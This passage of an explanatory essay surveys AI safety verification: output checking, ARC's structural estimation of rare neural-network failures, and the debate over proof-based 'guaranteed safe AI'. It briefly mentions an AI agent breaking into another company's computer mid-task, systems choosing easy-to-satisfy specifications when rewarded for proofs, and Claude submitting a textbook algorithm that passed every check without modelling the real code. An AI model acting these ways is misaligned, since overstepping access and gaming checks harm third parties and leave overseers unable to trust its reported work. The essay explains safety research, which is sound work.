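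The method is most useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For month plus three, software could compare each answer with a table of the twelve right answers, but that table would make the model unnecessary. The method doesn't work for translation, summaries, advice or honesty, because no program can determine whether the output is right. Checking only the final product also misses harm done along the way. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computer while writing a program, the program may still be correct.

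### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A random test of n inputs will probably miss failures much rarer than one in n. A proof could rule them out, but it has to allow for the worst case, which for neural networks is often far from their actual behaviour.

ARC is trying to develop heuristic arguments, which are built from a network's structure, as a proof would be, but treat anything left unexplained as random noise. They give estimates that further information could overturn.

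A single ReLU shows the advantage over sampling. If its input follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 draws to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001, and interval analysis would show only that the output is at least 0.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this idea to whole networks. Their method describes the activations at each layer by their averages, by how they vary together and, where more accuracy is needed, by quantities that measure how far they depart from a Gaussian distribution. These quantities are called cumulants. The calculation starts with the distribution of the inputs and updates the description at each layer:

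- When the layer multiplies the activations by its weights, the cumulants follow an exact rule.
- When the layer applies a function such as ReLU, the method replaces that function with a series of polynomials and keeps only the first few terms.

An abstract interpreter also passes a description through a program step by step, but its description covers every possible state. A list of cumulants doesn't, so it cannot rule anything out.

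For a network with n neurons per layer, the researchers prove that their method can reach a given average error about n times faster than sampling. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when the target error is sufficiently small. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, which matter most for safety.

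These networks were untrained, with random weights. The theorem also averages the error over all possible random networks, so it does not limit the error for any particular one. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to follow a network as training changes it, which he expects to be much harder.

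More broadly, ARC hopes that for any computation with a random input, some method that analyses the computation's structure can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling can. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how it could make an AI system safer. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They wouldn't need to find even one input that causes a catastrophe.

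ARC also conjectured that structural methods can always do strictly better than sampling, as measured by cumulative squared error. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n after n samples, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so sampling's cumulative error is infinite. ARC conjectured that some structural method always keeps this total finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) gives methods that do so for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But it also gives a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves the general conjecture. The original principle, that structural methods can at least match sampling, is still open.

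Such a method might estimate that the month vector fails on one prompt in a billion, even if no one had seen it fail. The method would have to work on trained transformers, and it would need a mathematical description of the prompts, which is much harder to write for ordinary language than for Gaussian noise. ARC itself has drawn attention to doubts about its programme. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommends three essays by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the obstacles to finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities.

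### Is proof the right goal for AI safety?

Researchers disagree about whether these substitutes are a stopgap or the best that anyone can expect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the goal should be proof or something close to it. In their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

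The best reason for this approach is that an argument covering every case in advance can deal with changing conditions and adversaries, which testing cannot. Proofs are also quickly becoming easier to produce, as the 123 libraries show, and a small, trusted program can check a proof written by a much more powerful and less trusted system.

Critics reply that the world model is a weaker part than the verifier. A proof about a system that acts in the world is only as good as that model, and even models of software, which is much easier to model than people or markets, are often wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which AI systems wrote formal models of existing programs. The models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching what the code does. When the researchers asked Claude to model one program's version of a well-known algorithm, it returned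 essentially the textbook version instead, which passed every check.

A small chance that the world model is wrong can matter more than the strength of the proof. Suppose a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. The overall limit is then just over 1 per cent, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it.

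Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They require the world model to cover only the effects relevant to the specification, and they recommend over-approximating those effects where feasible. Over-approximation makes program analysis sound, and it has the same drawback here. If the world model allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, it includes an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment, so no car on a two-way road is provably safe. Ruling out such swerves makes a proof possible but assumes something about drivers that may be false. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow several world models with different probabilities, which helps only if one of them is close enough to the truth.

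The other criticism is that nobody has written a precise definition of "does no harm", and rewarding a system for completing proofs encourages it to choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. Tolmach and Klaus make this point about AI-written proofs, although their company's business is verification. They consider this an engineering problem and point to seL4, the core of an operating system. A machine-checked proof shows that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires, but experts took years to write the code and prove it correct.

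A specification can be useful without capturing everything people care about. Proving that a program never reads past the end of an array doesn't show that the program is safe, but it rules out a common way of attacking software. People can also inspect a written specification, which they often can't do with the assumptions behind a test score. These are strong reasons to prove what can be stated precisely, but weaker reasons to think that proof could make a general-purpose AI system safe. Such a system can also do harm through persuasion or bad advice, for which no one has an adequate specification.

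ARC has a different objection. It considers worst-case proofs about large neural networks unworkable in themselves, even with a perfect specification and no outside world to model. This is the objection that matters for the month vector, because the right answers are easy to define and the task does not involve the outside world.
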